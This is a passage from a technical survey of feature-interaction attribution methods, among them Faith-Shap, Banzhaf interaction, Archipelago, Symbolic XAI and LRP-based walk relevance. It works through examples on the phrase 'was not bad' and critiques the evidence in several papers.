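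The weakness is that every score below the maximum order is a plain dividend, which in a long text is computed from inputs with almost all the words hidden.

### Faith-Shap

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, instead ask which scores best predict the model's masked outputs. They fit a formula with one coefficient for every group up to order *k*, weight the coalitions with the Shapley kernel, and require an exact match on the empty and the complete input. PolySHAP fits the same kind of formula but then folds the group coefficients back into single scores, whereas Faith-Shap reports them. Tsai and colleagues proved that no other fitted index of this kind satisfies all four extended Shapley axioms. For groups up to order *k*, the coefficients are:

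$$I_{\text{FS}}(S) = m(S) + (-1)^{k-s} \sum_{T} w(s,t)\, m(T), \qquad w(s,t) = \frac{s}{k+s} \binom{k}{s} \binom{t-1}{k} \Big/ \binom{t+k-1}{k+s}$$

Here *s* and *t* are the numbers of features in *S* and *T*, and the sum runs over every group *T* that contains *S* and has more than *k* features.

In the three-word phrase at order two, the triple's dividend adds 1/2 to each pair and −1/6 to each word. The score is then 6.5 for "not, bad" and −19/6 for "bad", the same values as k-SII gives. As a surrogate, these scores match the model on the empty and the complete phrase and are off by 1/6 on the other six coalitions, and their faithfulness is 0.995. The Shapley–Taylor scores are exact on five coalitions and off by 1/3 on the three pairs, and their faithfulness is 0.990.

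Faith-Shap and k-SII part ways only when there are four or more features. Suppose four features have a joint dividend of 1 and every other dividend is zero. At order two, the indices distribute it like this:

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| k-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |
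| Banzhaf interaction | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 |

The gap between k-SII and Faith-Shap widens with the size of the group. For a joint dividend of ten features, k-SII gives each feature −0.40 and each pair 0.11, while Faith-Shap gives −0.15 and 0.05.

Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on an invented team of 11 workers. One worker alone achieves nothing. In larger teams, each worker adds 1 and each pair loses 0.1 through friction, so sensible scores would be about 1 per worker and −0.1 per pair. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley–Taylor gives 0 and +0.1, so its pair score has the wrong sign, and the Shapley interaction index gives 0.5 and 0. The example favours Faith-Shap because only single-worker teams are irregular, and those are the teams that determine Shapley–Taylor's scores for single workers. The problem is still plausible, since language models also behave oddly on one-word texts.

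### Banzhaf interaction

Grabisch and Roubens also introduced the *Banzhaf interaction index*, which is the plain average of a group's interaction over all possible sets of other features. In terms of dividends, each additional feature in *T* halves the share:

$$I_{\text{B}}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|-|S|}}$$

The pair "not, bad" again gets 6.5. "Bad" gets −3 + 6/2 + 1/4 = 0.25, which is also its weight in the LIME surrogate that counts all coalitions equally.

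What sets this index apart is how it handles merged features. If an investigator treats "not bad" as one unit instead of two words, the unit's Banzhaf score is 2.5, the sum of the separate scores of "not" (2.25) and "bad" (0.25). The Shapley value fails this test, because the unit gets 2.5 while the two words get 8/3 between them. The property is useful for text, where the division into units is often arbitrary. Patel and colleagues proved that the Banzhaf interaction index is the only one that combines it with three other conditions:

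- The score does not depend on how the features are labelled.
- The score of the complete set of features is its dividend.
- A group whose interaction is at least as large in every context, and larger in one, gets a higher score.

The Banzhaf index does not satisfy efficiency, even for single features. It also has a fitted version, *Faith-Banzhaf*, which weights all coalitions equally. No formula of the same order has a higher R² than Faith-Banzhaf, whose R² for the three-word phrase is 0.996.

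### How much the choice matters

These are the scores of "was not bad" at order two:

| Index | was | not | bad | not, bad | Each pair with "was" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 7/3 | 1/3 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| k-SII and Faith-Shap | −1/6 | −7/6 | −19/6 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | −1 | −3 | 19/3 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 10.25 |

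"Not, bad" is the strongest pair by a wide margin in every row, but readers can misread the single scores. "Bad" is slightly positive in two rows and strongly negative in the others because the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices include part of the pair's effect in the single score and count it again in the pair's score.

In all three efficient indices, a feature's single score plus half of each pair score that includes it equals its Shapley value. For "bad", −19/6 + 7/2 and −3 + 10/3 both equal 1/3. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) calls this property *hierarchical efficiency*. The indices therefore differ only in how much of a feature's Shapley value they assign to the feature itself.

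These indices can still describe the same model differently. For example, a majority vote over three features outputs 1 if at least two are present. Any two features have an interaction of 1 when the third is hidden and −1 when it is present, and the Shapley interaction index averages these to 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues count this against the index, since a majority vote consists entirely of interaction. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3, but Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0, and it gives each feature 1/3, as if the features were additive. Although this is the best fit under Faith-Shap's weighting, it describes a majority vote poorly.

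Shapley–Taylor suits someone who wants to read each single-feature score as that feature's effect in isolation, and Faith-Shap suits someone who wants to predict the model's output on masked inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also conclude that the choice depends on the goal, because no method satisfies every axiom that researchers have proposed.

### Archipelago's objection

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) argue in *How does this interaction affect me?* that all such indices measure the wrong thing for a reader who wants to know what a group of words contributed. In one of their examples, Shapley–Taylor gives a positive score to the pair "bad" and "awful" in a negative review, just as the redundant words "awful, terrible" had a positive dividend. A reader may take this to mean that "bad, awful" made the review more positive.

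Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most of the influential pairs in a model of Boston house prices were substitutes in this sense. When the predicted price was below average, the scores for single features were negative but the scores for pairs were positive.

Tsang and colleagues' framework, *Archipelago*, separates two jobs. It uses non-additivity only to find the groups, and then scores each group by its total effect with everything else hidden:

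$$\phi(S) = v(S) - v(\emptyset)$$

This is the sum of all the dividends inside *S*. The pair "not, bad" gets 2, and "awful, terrible", whose dividend is 3, gets −3. The signs now match what a reader would expect.

To find the groups, Archipelago calculates the interaction of each pair twice, once with all other features present and once with all of them hidden, and averages the squares of the two values. It then merges pairs that share a feature, so no feature belongs to two groups. If every interacting pair ends up in a group, the group scores add up to *v(N)* − *v*(∅).

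In the three-word phrase, "not, bad" has a strength of (7² + 6²)/2 = 42.5, and each of the two pairs with "was" has a strength of 0.5. If all three pairs count, the words form one group with a score of 3, and the explanation just restates the prediction. If only the strongest pair counts, the explanation is 2 for "not, bad" and 0 for "was", which is easy to read but leaves 1 of the 3 unexplained. In a long text with many weak interactions, the explanation could depend almost entirely on the cutoff. The total effect also doesn't show whether the members of a group reinforce, replace or reverse one another, which the dividend was meant to show.

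### Three-way XOR

The *exclusive or* (XOR) of three binary inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the investigator replaces each hidden input with 0 or 1 with equal probability. If any input is hidden, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so *v(S)* is 1/2 for every incomplete coalition. When all three inputs are known, *v(S)* is 1 or 0. The dividends of all single features and pairs are therefore zero, and the triple has a dividend of +1/2 or −1/2.

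A summary of order two must place this dividend somewhere or lose it. When the output is 1, the pair scores are:

| Index | Maximum order two | Maximum order three |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| k-SII and Faith-Shap | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/6 | 0 |

When the output is 0, the signs reverse. At order two, each index makes the pairs appear to interact, although knowing two of the inputs reveals nothing about the output.

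Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, build on this example to argue more broadly that one signed number cannot separate what a feature contributes uniquely, what other features could also supply, and what appears only in combination. According to their theorem, pair scores on three-way XOR either equal zero or include a spurious share of the triple's effect.

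The theorem is much narrower than the argument. Aghilar and colleagues state that it is an exact result about this one function, not a general impossibility result, and they expect the same failure only where all the interaction is at order three or above. They also list Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap as returning zero for pairs, which is true only at a maximum order of three. At that order, the same list of scores includes ±1/2 for the triple, so the interaction is still reported. The problem in this example comes from looking only at pairs, not from using signed numbers.

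The majority vote is a stronger example in their favour. If two features are synergistic in one context and redundant in another, their average interaction can be zero, and an index that reports only the average hides both effects.

### A three-part profile

Aghilar and colleagues propose to describe each feature by the range of its effects. Their method, *Stochastic Hi-Fi*, measures how much adding a feature reduces the model's prediction error in every context, that is, for every coalition of the other features. Three of these gains define the profile:

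- **Unique**: the smallest gain in any context.
- **Redundant**: the gain when the feature is alone, minus the smallest gain.
- **Synergistic**: the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when the feature is alone.

For XOR, each feature has a gain of 1/2 if the other two are known and 0 otherwise, so its profile is 0, 0 and 1/2. The same arithmetic works on scores as well as errors. For the three two-feature models with identical Shapley values, the profile is purely redundant when either feature is enough, purely synergistic when both are necessary, and purely unique when each adds half. "Bad" changes the phrase's score by −3, −3, 3 or 4, so its profile is −3, 0 and 7.

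The profile doesn't show which other features a feature interacts with, although Aghilar and colleagues define similar maximum values for pairs. It also depends on extremes, so one unusual context out of thousands can determine it. With many features, the method can only sample the contexts and may miss the true minimum, which would make the unique part look too large.

Aghilar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. On small networks trained to compute XOR, they report that it recovered up to 411 times as much interaction as the pair indices. This figure is hard to reconcile with the theorem, which gives the Shapley interaction index a pair score of 1/4, half the synergy of 1/2. Averaging positive and negative scores over many inputs might explain the discrepancy. On a synthetic dataset with eight features and known effects, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.98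 for the unique part and 0.91 for the synergy of pairs.

The second test treated ten attention heads of the language model GPT-2 as the features. Attention heads are components that move information between words, and these ten help the model identify who receives something in a sentence with two names. With ten heads, all 1,024 coalitions could be run. Heads that detect a repeated name and heads that continue earlier patterns were redundant (redundancy 0.226, synergy 0). The pattern-continuing head was synergistic with heads that suppress the repeated name (synergy 0.383, redundancy 0.003). One head had an effect of −0.235 by itself but a synergy of 1.018, so a test of single heads would have missed most of its role.

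The third test, on 880 chest X-rays, compared maps of important regions. Deleting the regions that Stochastic Hi-Fi ranked highest reduced the area under the prediction curve to 0.269, compared with 0.332 for the popular method GradCAM (lower is better). But GradCAM did worse than a random map, which scored 0.309, so Integrated Gradients, at 0.294, is the more informative comparison. The test also provides little evidence about interactions, since it only ranks single regions.

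### Labels for how a feature acts

Oh uses two simple logic functions to show a related problem. If hidden inputs again take the values 0 and 1 at random, an OR with both inputs equal to 1 has the same pair interaction, −1/4, as an AND with inputs 1 and 0. The second input makes the first unnecessary in the OR but switches it off in the AND, and an explanation that gives −1/4 for both doesn't show this difference.

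Oh's method compares four versions of the input: the complete one, one with only the feature of interest replaced, one with everything else replaced, and one with everything replaced. They give three effects:

| Effect of the first input | Calculation | OR at (1, 1) | AND at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | feature alone − everything replaced | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| In context | complete input − feature replaced | 0 | 0 |
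| Remaining features | feature replaced − everything replaced | 1/4 | −1/4 |

The interaction is the difference between the in-context and standalone effects, which is −1/4 in both columns. The two functions differ only in the last row. The method labels the first input *redundant* in the OR, where the remaining input reproduces the effect that the first one lost, and *gated* in the AND, where it does not. The other labels are *inactive*, *standalone*, *amplified* (stronger in context) and *reversed* (opposite signs alone and in context). In "was not bad", "bad" has a standalone effect of −3 and an in-context effect of 4, so it is reversed. "Not" is also reversed, and "was" is amplified.

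Interaction values alone were never enough to distinguish redundant features from gated ones on test functions with known logic, while Oh's labels identified them with an accuracy of 0.74–0.76. The advantage comes from the labels, not from how the effects are estimated. When Oh applied the same rules to Shapley interaction values and added the effect of the remaining features, overall accuracy was 0.88–0.91, slightly higher than the original method's 0.86–0.88. Oh's method was also slightly worse than the established indices at finding which pairs interact.

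A label compares one feature with all the others together, so it is not enough to identify which of them is responsible. To find the interacting feature, Oh ranks the features by the size of their interaction with all the others, then calculates pair interactions among the top 12. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large standalone effect, and its interaction changed sign at a body mass index of 30.

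## Turning interaction scores into logical statements

Oh's labels compare one feature with all the others together. Symbolic XAI, which Schnake and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores statements about specific relationships between features, for instance that "bad" counts as praise only when "not" accompanies it. The user writes a logical formula, called a *query*, about which features are present or absent, and the method adds up the dividends that match it.

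The journal version, by Schnake, Jafari and colleagues (2025), presents the method as a way to connect two older kinds of explanation. Heat maps show which features matter but not how they combine. Rule-based explanations are logical formulas, but they often misrepresent how the model reaches its decision, or they only work for models designed to be explained.

### Scoring a query

The calculation has four steps:

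1. Split the prediction into dividends, one for each subset *L* of the features.
2. Write a query *q* using features, AND and NOT.
3. For each subset, check whether the query is true when exactly the features in *L* are present. Set $\lambda_L(q)$ to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false.
4. Multiply each dividend by $\lambda_L(q)$ and by a weight $\eta_L$, and add up the results.

$$A(q) = \sum_{L \subseteq N} \eta_L\, \lambda_L(q)\, m(L)$$

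The result, *A(q)*, is the relevance of the query. With every weight set to 1, "was not bad" gives these results, where a tick means that the query is true for the subset:

| Subset | Dividend | not AND bad | not AND NOT bad | bad AND NOT not | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | | | | ✓ |
| was | 0 | | | | ✓ |
| not | −1 | | ✓ | | |
| bad | −3 | | | ✓ | |
| was, not | 0 | | ✓ | | |
| was, bad | 0 | | | ✓ | |
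| not, bad | 6 | ✓ | | | |
| was, not, bad | 1 | ✓ | | | |
| **Relevance** | **3** | **7** | **−1** | **−3** | **0** |

Each subset makes exactly one of the four queries true, so the four queries' scores add up to 3, the score of the phrase. The two words contribute 7 together, which outweighs the −4 they contribute without each other. None of the queries includes "was", so subsets count whether or not they contain it, which is why "not AND bad" gets 7 rather than the pair's dividend of 6.

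Each query is true or false for a subset of features, not for the whole phrase. The phrase "was not bad" contains "bad", but the query "NOT bad" still has a score because some of the dividends don't involve that word. The score does not mean that a missing word influenced the model.

### AND, NOT and sets of features

AND and NOT are enough to write any logical formula. "*x* OR *y*" is the same as "NOT (NOT *x* AND NOT *y*)", and "if *x* then *y*" is the same as "NOT (*x* AND NOT *y*)". Any formula is fully described by the subsets for which it is true. AND and NOT can single out each of these subsets, and OR can join them.

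In the example, "not OR bad" scores 7 − 1 − 3 = 3. "Exactly one of not and bad" scores −1 − 3 = −4. "If bad then not" scores 7 − 1 + 0 = 6. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so this score includes every subset without "bad". An implication can therefore get a high score from features that have nothing to do with it.

A query can also name a set of features, and here the convention is easy to misread. The presence of a set *S* means that at least one of its members is present:

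$$\lambda_L(S) = 1 \text{ if } L \cap S \neq \varnothing, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The query {not, bad} is therefore the same as "not OR bad" and scores 3, while "not AND bad" scores 7. This convention is useful when one meaningful part of the input covers several features. In a photograph of a face, for example, the mouth may cover several patches, and an interaction that involves any of those patches involves the mouth. The score for "mouth AND eyes" is then the sum of all dividends that include at least one patch from each.

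This OR only selects which dividends to add up. It differs from the OR rules that some other methods fit to a network's outputs.

### Queries that need only a few model runs

The query "NOT bad" is true for exactly the subsets that the words "was" and "not" can form. The dividends of those subsets add up to the model's output for "was not", which is −1. With weights of 1, the same holds for any set of features:

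$$A(\text{NOT } S) = v(N \setminus S)$$

One run of the model with *S* hidden gives the answer, and nobody has to calculate a dividend. Other queries also reduce to a few masked outputs:

| Query | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NOT bad | *v*(was, not) | −1 |
| bad | *v(N)* − *v*(was, not) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| not AND bad | *v(N)* − *v*(was, bad) − *v*(was, not) + *v*(was) | 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 7 |
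| bad AND NOT not | *v*(was, bad) − *v*(was) | −3 − 0 = −3 |
| {not, bad} AND NOT was | *v*(not, bad) − *v*(∅) | 2 − 0 = 2 |

Several of these queries give familiar scores. The query "bad" gives the occlusion score, "not AND bad" gives the discrete derivative with all other features present, and the last query gives Archipelago's score for the group. With these weights, Symbolic XAI contributes a common language in which a user can freely combine existing measurements of the model, but it adds no new measurements.

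A query about *k* features needs at most 2ᵏ runs, regardless of the input's length. For each combination of these features being present or absent, the relevance is the discrete derivative of the present ones, with the absent ones hidden and all other features left in place. Any query about "not" and "bad" in a 300-word review therefore takes at most four runs, compared with 2³⁰⁰ for the full list of dividends.

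The scores still depend on the baseline, and noise still accumulates in queries that join many features with AND. If *v*(∅) is not zero, it also counts towards every query that is true when all features are absent, such as "NOT bad".

### Occlusion weights and Shapley weights

Setting every weight to 1 gives the occlusion version of the method. Setting the weight of each subset to 1/|*L*| gives the Shapley version, in which the query for a single feature returns its Shapley value. (The empty subset has no such weight and has to be left out.)

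| Query | Weights of 1 | Weights of 1/\|*L*\| |
|---|---|---|
| not | 6 | 7/3 |
| bad | 4 | 1/3 |
| not AND bad | 7 | 6/2 + 1/3 = 10/3 |
| not AND NOT bad | −1 | −1 |
| bad AND NOT not | −3 | −3 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| **Total of the last four** | **3** | **−2/3** |

Shapley values add up to the prediction because each dividend is counted once for every member of its group, and the weights compensate for this repetition. The last four queries count each dividend only once, so the weights shrink the dividends of large groups with no repetition to offset it. The total is −2/3, although the phrase scores 3.

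The shortcut of using masked outputs also fails with Shapley weights. "NOT was" scores −1 − 3 + 6/2 = −1, but the model's output with "was" hidden is 2. Shapley weights therefore make sense for single features, but weights of 1 are better for logical statements.

### Searching for a query

Users don't always know which query to ask. A query can be true or false for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of features, so three features allow 256 different queries and five allow more than four billion.

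Schnake and colleagues therefore search for a query automatically. Each candidate gives a list of ones and zeros, one for each subset, and the search picks the candidate whose list correlates most strongly with the dividends. To keep this feasible, they consider only subsets of at most four features and only formulas of a restricted form. The size limit reduces the number of subsets for an input with 20 features from about a million to 6,195, but it also prevents the search from detecting interactions among five or more features.

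We can calculate the ordinary correlation by hand for the three-word phrase:

| Query | Correlation with the eight dividends |
|---|---|
| bad | 0.26 |
| not | 0.47 |
| not AND bad | 0.75 |
| not AND bad AND NOT was | 0.89 |

No other query does better than the last one. It is true only for the pair "not, bad", which has by far the largest dividend. The word "was" adds 1 to the score when the other two words are present, but the query contains "NOT was", which a reader could take to mean that "was" weakens the effect. The search leaves out the dividend of 1 because it is much smaller than 6, so including it would lower the correlation.

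The winning query also leaves out the −3 that "bad" contributes by itself. A single query identifies the largest positive dividends, so treating it as a summary of the model's whole strategy is risky. Reporting the scores of all four combinations of "not" and "bad" would be more informative and almost as short.

### Dividends from relevance propagation

The formula for *A(q)* only requires terms that add up to the prediction. Masking produces such terms, and so does *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which traces a prediction backwards through a neural network.

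LRP begins with the output and treats it as an amount of relevance to distribute. At each layer, it divides the relevance $R_j$ of a neuron among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed. In its simplest form, the rule is:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{h_i\, w_{ij}}{\sum_k h_k\, w_{kj}}\; R_j$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron *i* and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron *j*. The total score stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores of the input features add up to the output.

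A variant called GNN-LRP keeps track of the whole path, or *walk*, that each portion of relevance takes. It was designed for graph neural networks, where information passes between nodes such as atoms. The same idea works for transformers, where information passes between words. Each walk visits some set of features, and the term for a subset *L* is the total relevance of the walks that visit exactly those features:

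$$m(L) = \sum_{W:\ \text{set}(W) = L} R_W$$

In an invented example, a small network scores "not bad" at 2. Half of that score comes from the upper-layer position of "not" and half from the upper-layer position of "bad". The upper-layer position of "not" gets 60% of its value from the word "not" and 40% from the word "bad". The upper-layer position of "bad" gets 70% from "not" and 30% from "bad".

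| Walk | Calculation | Relevance | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, not | 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.6 | not |
| not, bad | 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.4 | not, bad |
| bad, not | 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.7 | not, bad |
| bad, bad | 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.3 | bad |

Propagation gives 0.6 for "not", 0.3 for "bad" and 1.1 for the pair, while masking gives −1, −3 and 6. Both sets add up to 2, but "bad" is positive under propagation and negative under masking. Masking runs the model on "bad" alone, which scores −3. Propagation runs the network only on the complete phrase and divides up the activations, and by then "not" has already changed how the network represents "bad". Real networks also produce negative shares, so the two methods may differ less than they do here.

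These are the main differences between the two sources:

| | Perturbation | Propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | outputs only | weights and activations |
| Inputs that the model processes | masked versions, often unnatural | the original only |
| Choice that affects the result | the baseline | the propagation rule |
| Meaning of "NOT *S*" | output with *S* hidden | relevance of the walks that avoid *S* |
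| Highest possible order | the number of features | the number of layers that mix features, plus one |

The last row holds because a walk moves to at most one new feature in each layer. A network that mixes words in three layers therefore has no walk that visits more than four words, so propagation gives every group of five or more words a term of zero, whatever the network computes. Masking has no such limit, and a single neuron that responds only when ten features are all present produces a tenth-order dividend.

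Multiplications, a common way for networks to make features interact, are another weak point. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) describes how propagation rules typically ignore some of the inputs to a multiplication. When a signal passes through a gate, one common rule assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. If "not" acted only by closing a gate on "bad", this rule would assign no relevance to "not" for that effect.

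Schnake and colleagues prove that the two approaches are consistent, but these differences remain. Their proof applies the dividend formula to the relevance of the walks inside each subset, and this relevance can differ from the model's output on a masked input.

Propagation can also use the shortcut for simple queries. A network with 12 layers and 20 words has far too many walks to list, but an algorithm can add up all the walks inside a subset in one backward pass. The query "NOT bad" then takes a single pass that skips the positions of "bad".

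### How closely propagation matches intervention

Xiong and colleagues turned walk relevance into a more general framework. They treat it like a probability that can be negative. The relevance of all walks together is 1, the relevance of no walks is 0, and separate sets of walks add up. Writing $a_1$ for the relevance of the walks that avoid the set $S_1$, $a_2$ for those that avoid $S_2$ and $a_{12}$ for those that avoid both, the basic queries become:

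$$A(\text{NOT } S_1) = a_1, \qquad A(S_1) = 1 - a_1$$

$$A(S_1 \text{ AND } S_2) = 1 - a_1 - a_2 + a_{12}$$

The same formulas work on masked outputs divided by the prediction. For "was not bad", the scores without "not", without "bad" and without both are −3, −1 and 0. Dividing them by the prediction, 3, gives −1, −1/3 and 0, so "not AND bad" scores 1 + 1 + 1/3 + 0 = 7/3. The two words jointly account for 233% of the prediction, and the other queries bring the total back to 100%. Such shares are hard to read as proportions, and with masked outputs they become very large if the prediction is close to zero.

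The framework also covers neurons inside the network, so Xiong and colleagues could compare propagation with direct intervention. They removed sets of neurons from different layers and calculated the joint effect by inclusion-exclusion. For two sets, this is the same calculation as for "not AND bad" above. They measured how well several scores correlated with this effect, both for a small digit classifier on the whole MNIST test set and for VGG16, a much larger image classifier, on 100 photographs.

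| Units removed | Joint relevance of walks | Sum of separate LRP scores | Effect of removing all units together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, two layers | 0.947 | 0.457 | 0.196 |
| Digit classifier, three layers | 0.447 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| VGG16, channels in two layers | 0.528 | 0.0005 | 0.043 |
| VGG16, clusters in two layers | 0.399 | 0.332 | 0.344 |

Joint relevance was the best predictor in every row, and in the small network it closely matched the two-layer interventions. Agreement was much weaker with three layers and in the larger network. A correlation of 0.399 means a linear prediction from the propagated scores would account for only about 16% of the variation in measured effects. The figures describe neurons in different layers, so they are only indirect evidence about queries on input features such as words. They still suggest that propagated interactions are not a safe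 substitute for measured ones in large networks.

Another test showed why the relevance has to be normalised at each layer. Xiong and colleagues trained a recurrent network on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the class. With normalisation, step 80 got by far the highest relevance. Without it, the scores of the earliest steps exploded, because relevance grew at every step as it was passed back through the sequence.

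Xiong and colleagues also considered a version in which a walk counts in proportion to how many of its neurons belong to the chosen set. Its scores add up across neurons, but they changed little when a different set was chosen, because walks that only partly pass through the set still count. Xiong and colleagues only sketch a perturbation-based version of the whole framework, which would perturb every neuron outside the walk.

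### Tests on text, faces and molecules

Schnake and colleagues tested Symbolic XAI on sentiment models, images of faces and a molecule. They name propagation as the source of the terms only for an illustration with sentiment and face examples, so readers have to infer the source for the experiments below.

The Symbolic XAI results most likely rely on propagation. Xiong and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Symbolic XAI, describe walk relevance as the method's starting point. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose team developed the method, describes it as an extension of LRP. If so, the results provide little evidence of how well queries work with dividends from masking.

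**Phrase labels.** Schnake and colleagues compared the relevance of queries with human phrase labels from two collections of film reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and Movie Reviews. A phrase *S* can have two scores. The query *S* includes every interaction between the phrase and its context, while "*S* AND NOT the rest" includes only contributions from within the phrase. For "not bad" in the three-word example, the scores are 3 and 2, respectively.

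The right query depends on how people made the labels. If they rated a phrase without seeing the sentence, the query without context is the fair comparison. If they marked a passage as evidence for a whole review's verdict, the query should include the context. Agreement with human labels is also an imperfect test of an explanation, because if a model misreads a phrase, a correct explanation of that model should disagree with the label.

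Input flipping, like the test for RISE, hides or reveals features in the order given by an explanation. Schnake and colleagues ran it on two sets of texts, one of 170 and one of 97. The test is meaningful for propagation because the scores are computed from the complete text and then used to predict the model's output on incomplete text.

With masking, the test would be meaningless because the explanation's scores would be the same model outputs that the test records. Suppose the goal is to lower the score of "was not bad" as much as possible by hiding one word. The queries "NOT was", "NOT not" and "NOT bad" score 2, −3 and −1, which are the model's outputs with each word hidden. The explanation therefore ranks "not" first, and no other method could choose a better first word. For longer sequences, choosing the best word at each step may miss the best overall order, but the explanation would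 still be based on the test's own results.

In a sentence of the form "A but B", such as "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", B usually determines the overall verdict. Schnake and colleagues ran their query search on 36 such sentences. They also tested on 410 sentences whether B alone is enough for the model. It was correct on 346 of them (84.39%) when it used only B, and on 347 (84.63%) otherwise.

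This evidence is useful because it comes from changing the input, so it doesn't depend on how the dividends were calculated. It shows that the model rarely needs A to classify these sentences correctly, but A could still change the score without changing the class. Accuracy could also stay the same because removing A corrects some predictions and spoils as many others. A test with only A would help show how much of the accuracy depends specifically on B.

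Sentences like these would also be good for comparing the two sources of dividends, since masking takes only eight runs per sentence when A, "but" and B are the three features.

The face examples apply queries to regions of an image. The results are hard to verify because nobody knows independently which combination of regions the classifier uses.

The pair scores are easier to judge for the molecule with the moving hydrogen atom because chemists know that one oxygen–hydrogen bond breaks and another forms. The scores match this change. However, the distances between these atoms also change as the hydrogen moves, so many methods that score pairs of atoms might show a similar pattern. Propagation is a sensible choice here because masking would require the network to predict the energy of a molecule with atoms missing, which may be very different from anything in its training data.

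### Marker genes in single cells

In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) used Symbolic XAI to study models that identify cell types from gene activity. Biologists recognise cell types by *marker genes*, but closely related types often share markers. Jafari and colleagues wanted to know whether a model uses shared markers by themselves or only in combination with the cell's other genes.

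They examined four pairs of closely related immune cells, all of them types of T cell. Each pair shared two marker genes. For each cell that the model classified correctly, they explained the difference between the logits of the two types, so a positive score supports one type and a negative score supports the other. They compared two queries, with *S* as the shared markers and *O* as all the other genes:

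- **Full context**: *S*, which includes every term that involves at least one of the two markers.
- **No context**: *S* AND NOT *O*, which includes only the terms for each marker alone and for the two together.

The terms came from propagation. In both models that Jafari and colleagues tested, the scores without context were close to zero for all four pairs, while the scores with context varied widely and often favoured one type. Some of these shifts made biological sense. The genes CCL5 and GZMA, for example, appeared much more often in the input for one type of cell than for the other, and the scores shifted towards that type. Jafari and colleagues concluded that shared markers indicate little about the type by themselves and become informative mainly through the other genes.

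This is plausible, but part of the difference follows from the definitions. One of the models takes up to 1,000 genes per cell as input. The query without context adds up three terms, while the query with context covers three quarters of all possible subsets, so almost any two genes might show the same pattern. Repeating the analysis with randomly chosen pairs of genes would show whether the pattern is specific to the markers.

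The models' design may also contribute. Both classifiers predict the cell type from a single summary position, so all relevance starts there and has to reach the two markers without passing through any other gene.

Jafari and colleagues tested whether propagation suits these models. They masked genes from most to least relevant and then in reverse, and measured the gap between the two output curves, where a larger gap indicates a better ranking. For the version of one model built on the language model Gemma2, the gap was 1.085 with the LRP rules they adopted and 0.068 with Integrated Gradients, a popular gradient-based alternative. But this test evaluates only the ranking of single genes, so it doesn't show whether the interactions between genes are correct.

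Masking could provide a direct check with four runs per cell. The full-context score is the output for the complete cell minus the output with both markers hidden. The score without context is the output with only the markers kept minus the output with everything hidden. However, a cell with only two active genes is a very unnatural input, and the result would depend on the baseline.

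## Describing a network by a few AND and OR rules

Symbolic XAI scores one logical statement at a time. Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the larger claim that a short list of AND and OR rules can reproduce a trained network's outputs on every masked version of an input. The group regards these rules as the patterns the network uses to reach its prediction. It had published more than 30 papers on the idea by 2024.

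### AND rules and OR rules

An AND rule adds a fixed amount to the output when the mask keeps every feature in a group. An OR rule adds its amount when the mask keeps at least one feature in the group. For a coalition *T*, the rules together predict

$$h(T) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subseteq T} I_{\text{and}}(S) + \sum_{S \cap T \neq \emptyset} I_{\text{or}}(S)$$

OR rules are useful when features can stand in for one another. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises the sky from any one of several blue patches. With ten such patches, a single OR rule fully describes this behaviour. Describing it with AND rules alone would take 1,023 rules, one for each possible group of patches, with strengths that alternate in sign as the groups get larger.

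If we use only AND rules, their strengths are the Harsanyi dividends. If we use only OR rules, the strengths come from a mirror image of the dividend formula, which starts from the complete input and hides features:

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(N \setminus T)$$

For a single feature, this is the occlusion score. For a pair, it is the interaction in the presence of all other features, with the sign reversed, so "not OR bad" gets −7. The table shows these two descriptions of "was not bad" and two that mix both kinds of rule:

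| Rule | AND only | OR only | First mix | Second mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| bad | −3 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| not AND bad | 6 | – | 5 | 3 |
| was AND not AND bad | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| was OR not | – | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| was OR bad | – | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| not OR bad | – | −7 | −1 | −3 |
| was OR not OR bad | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
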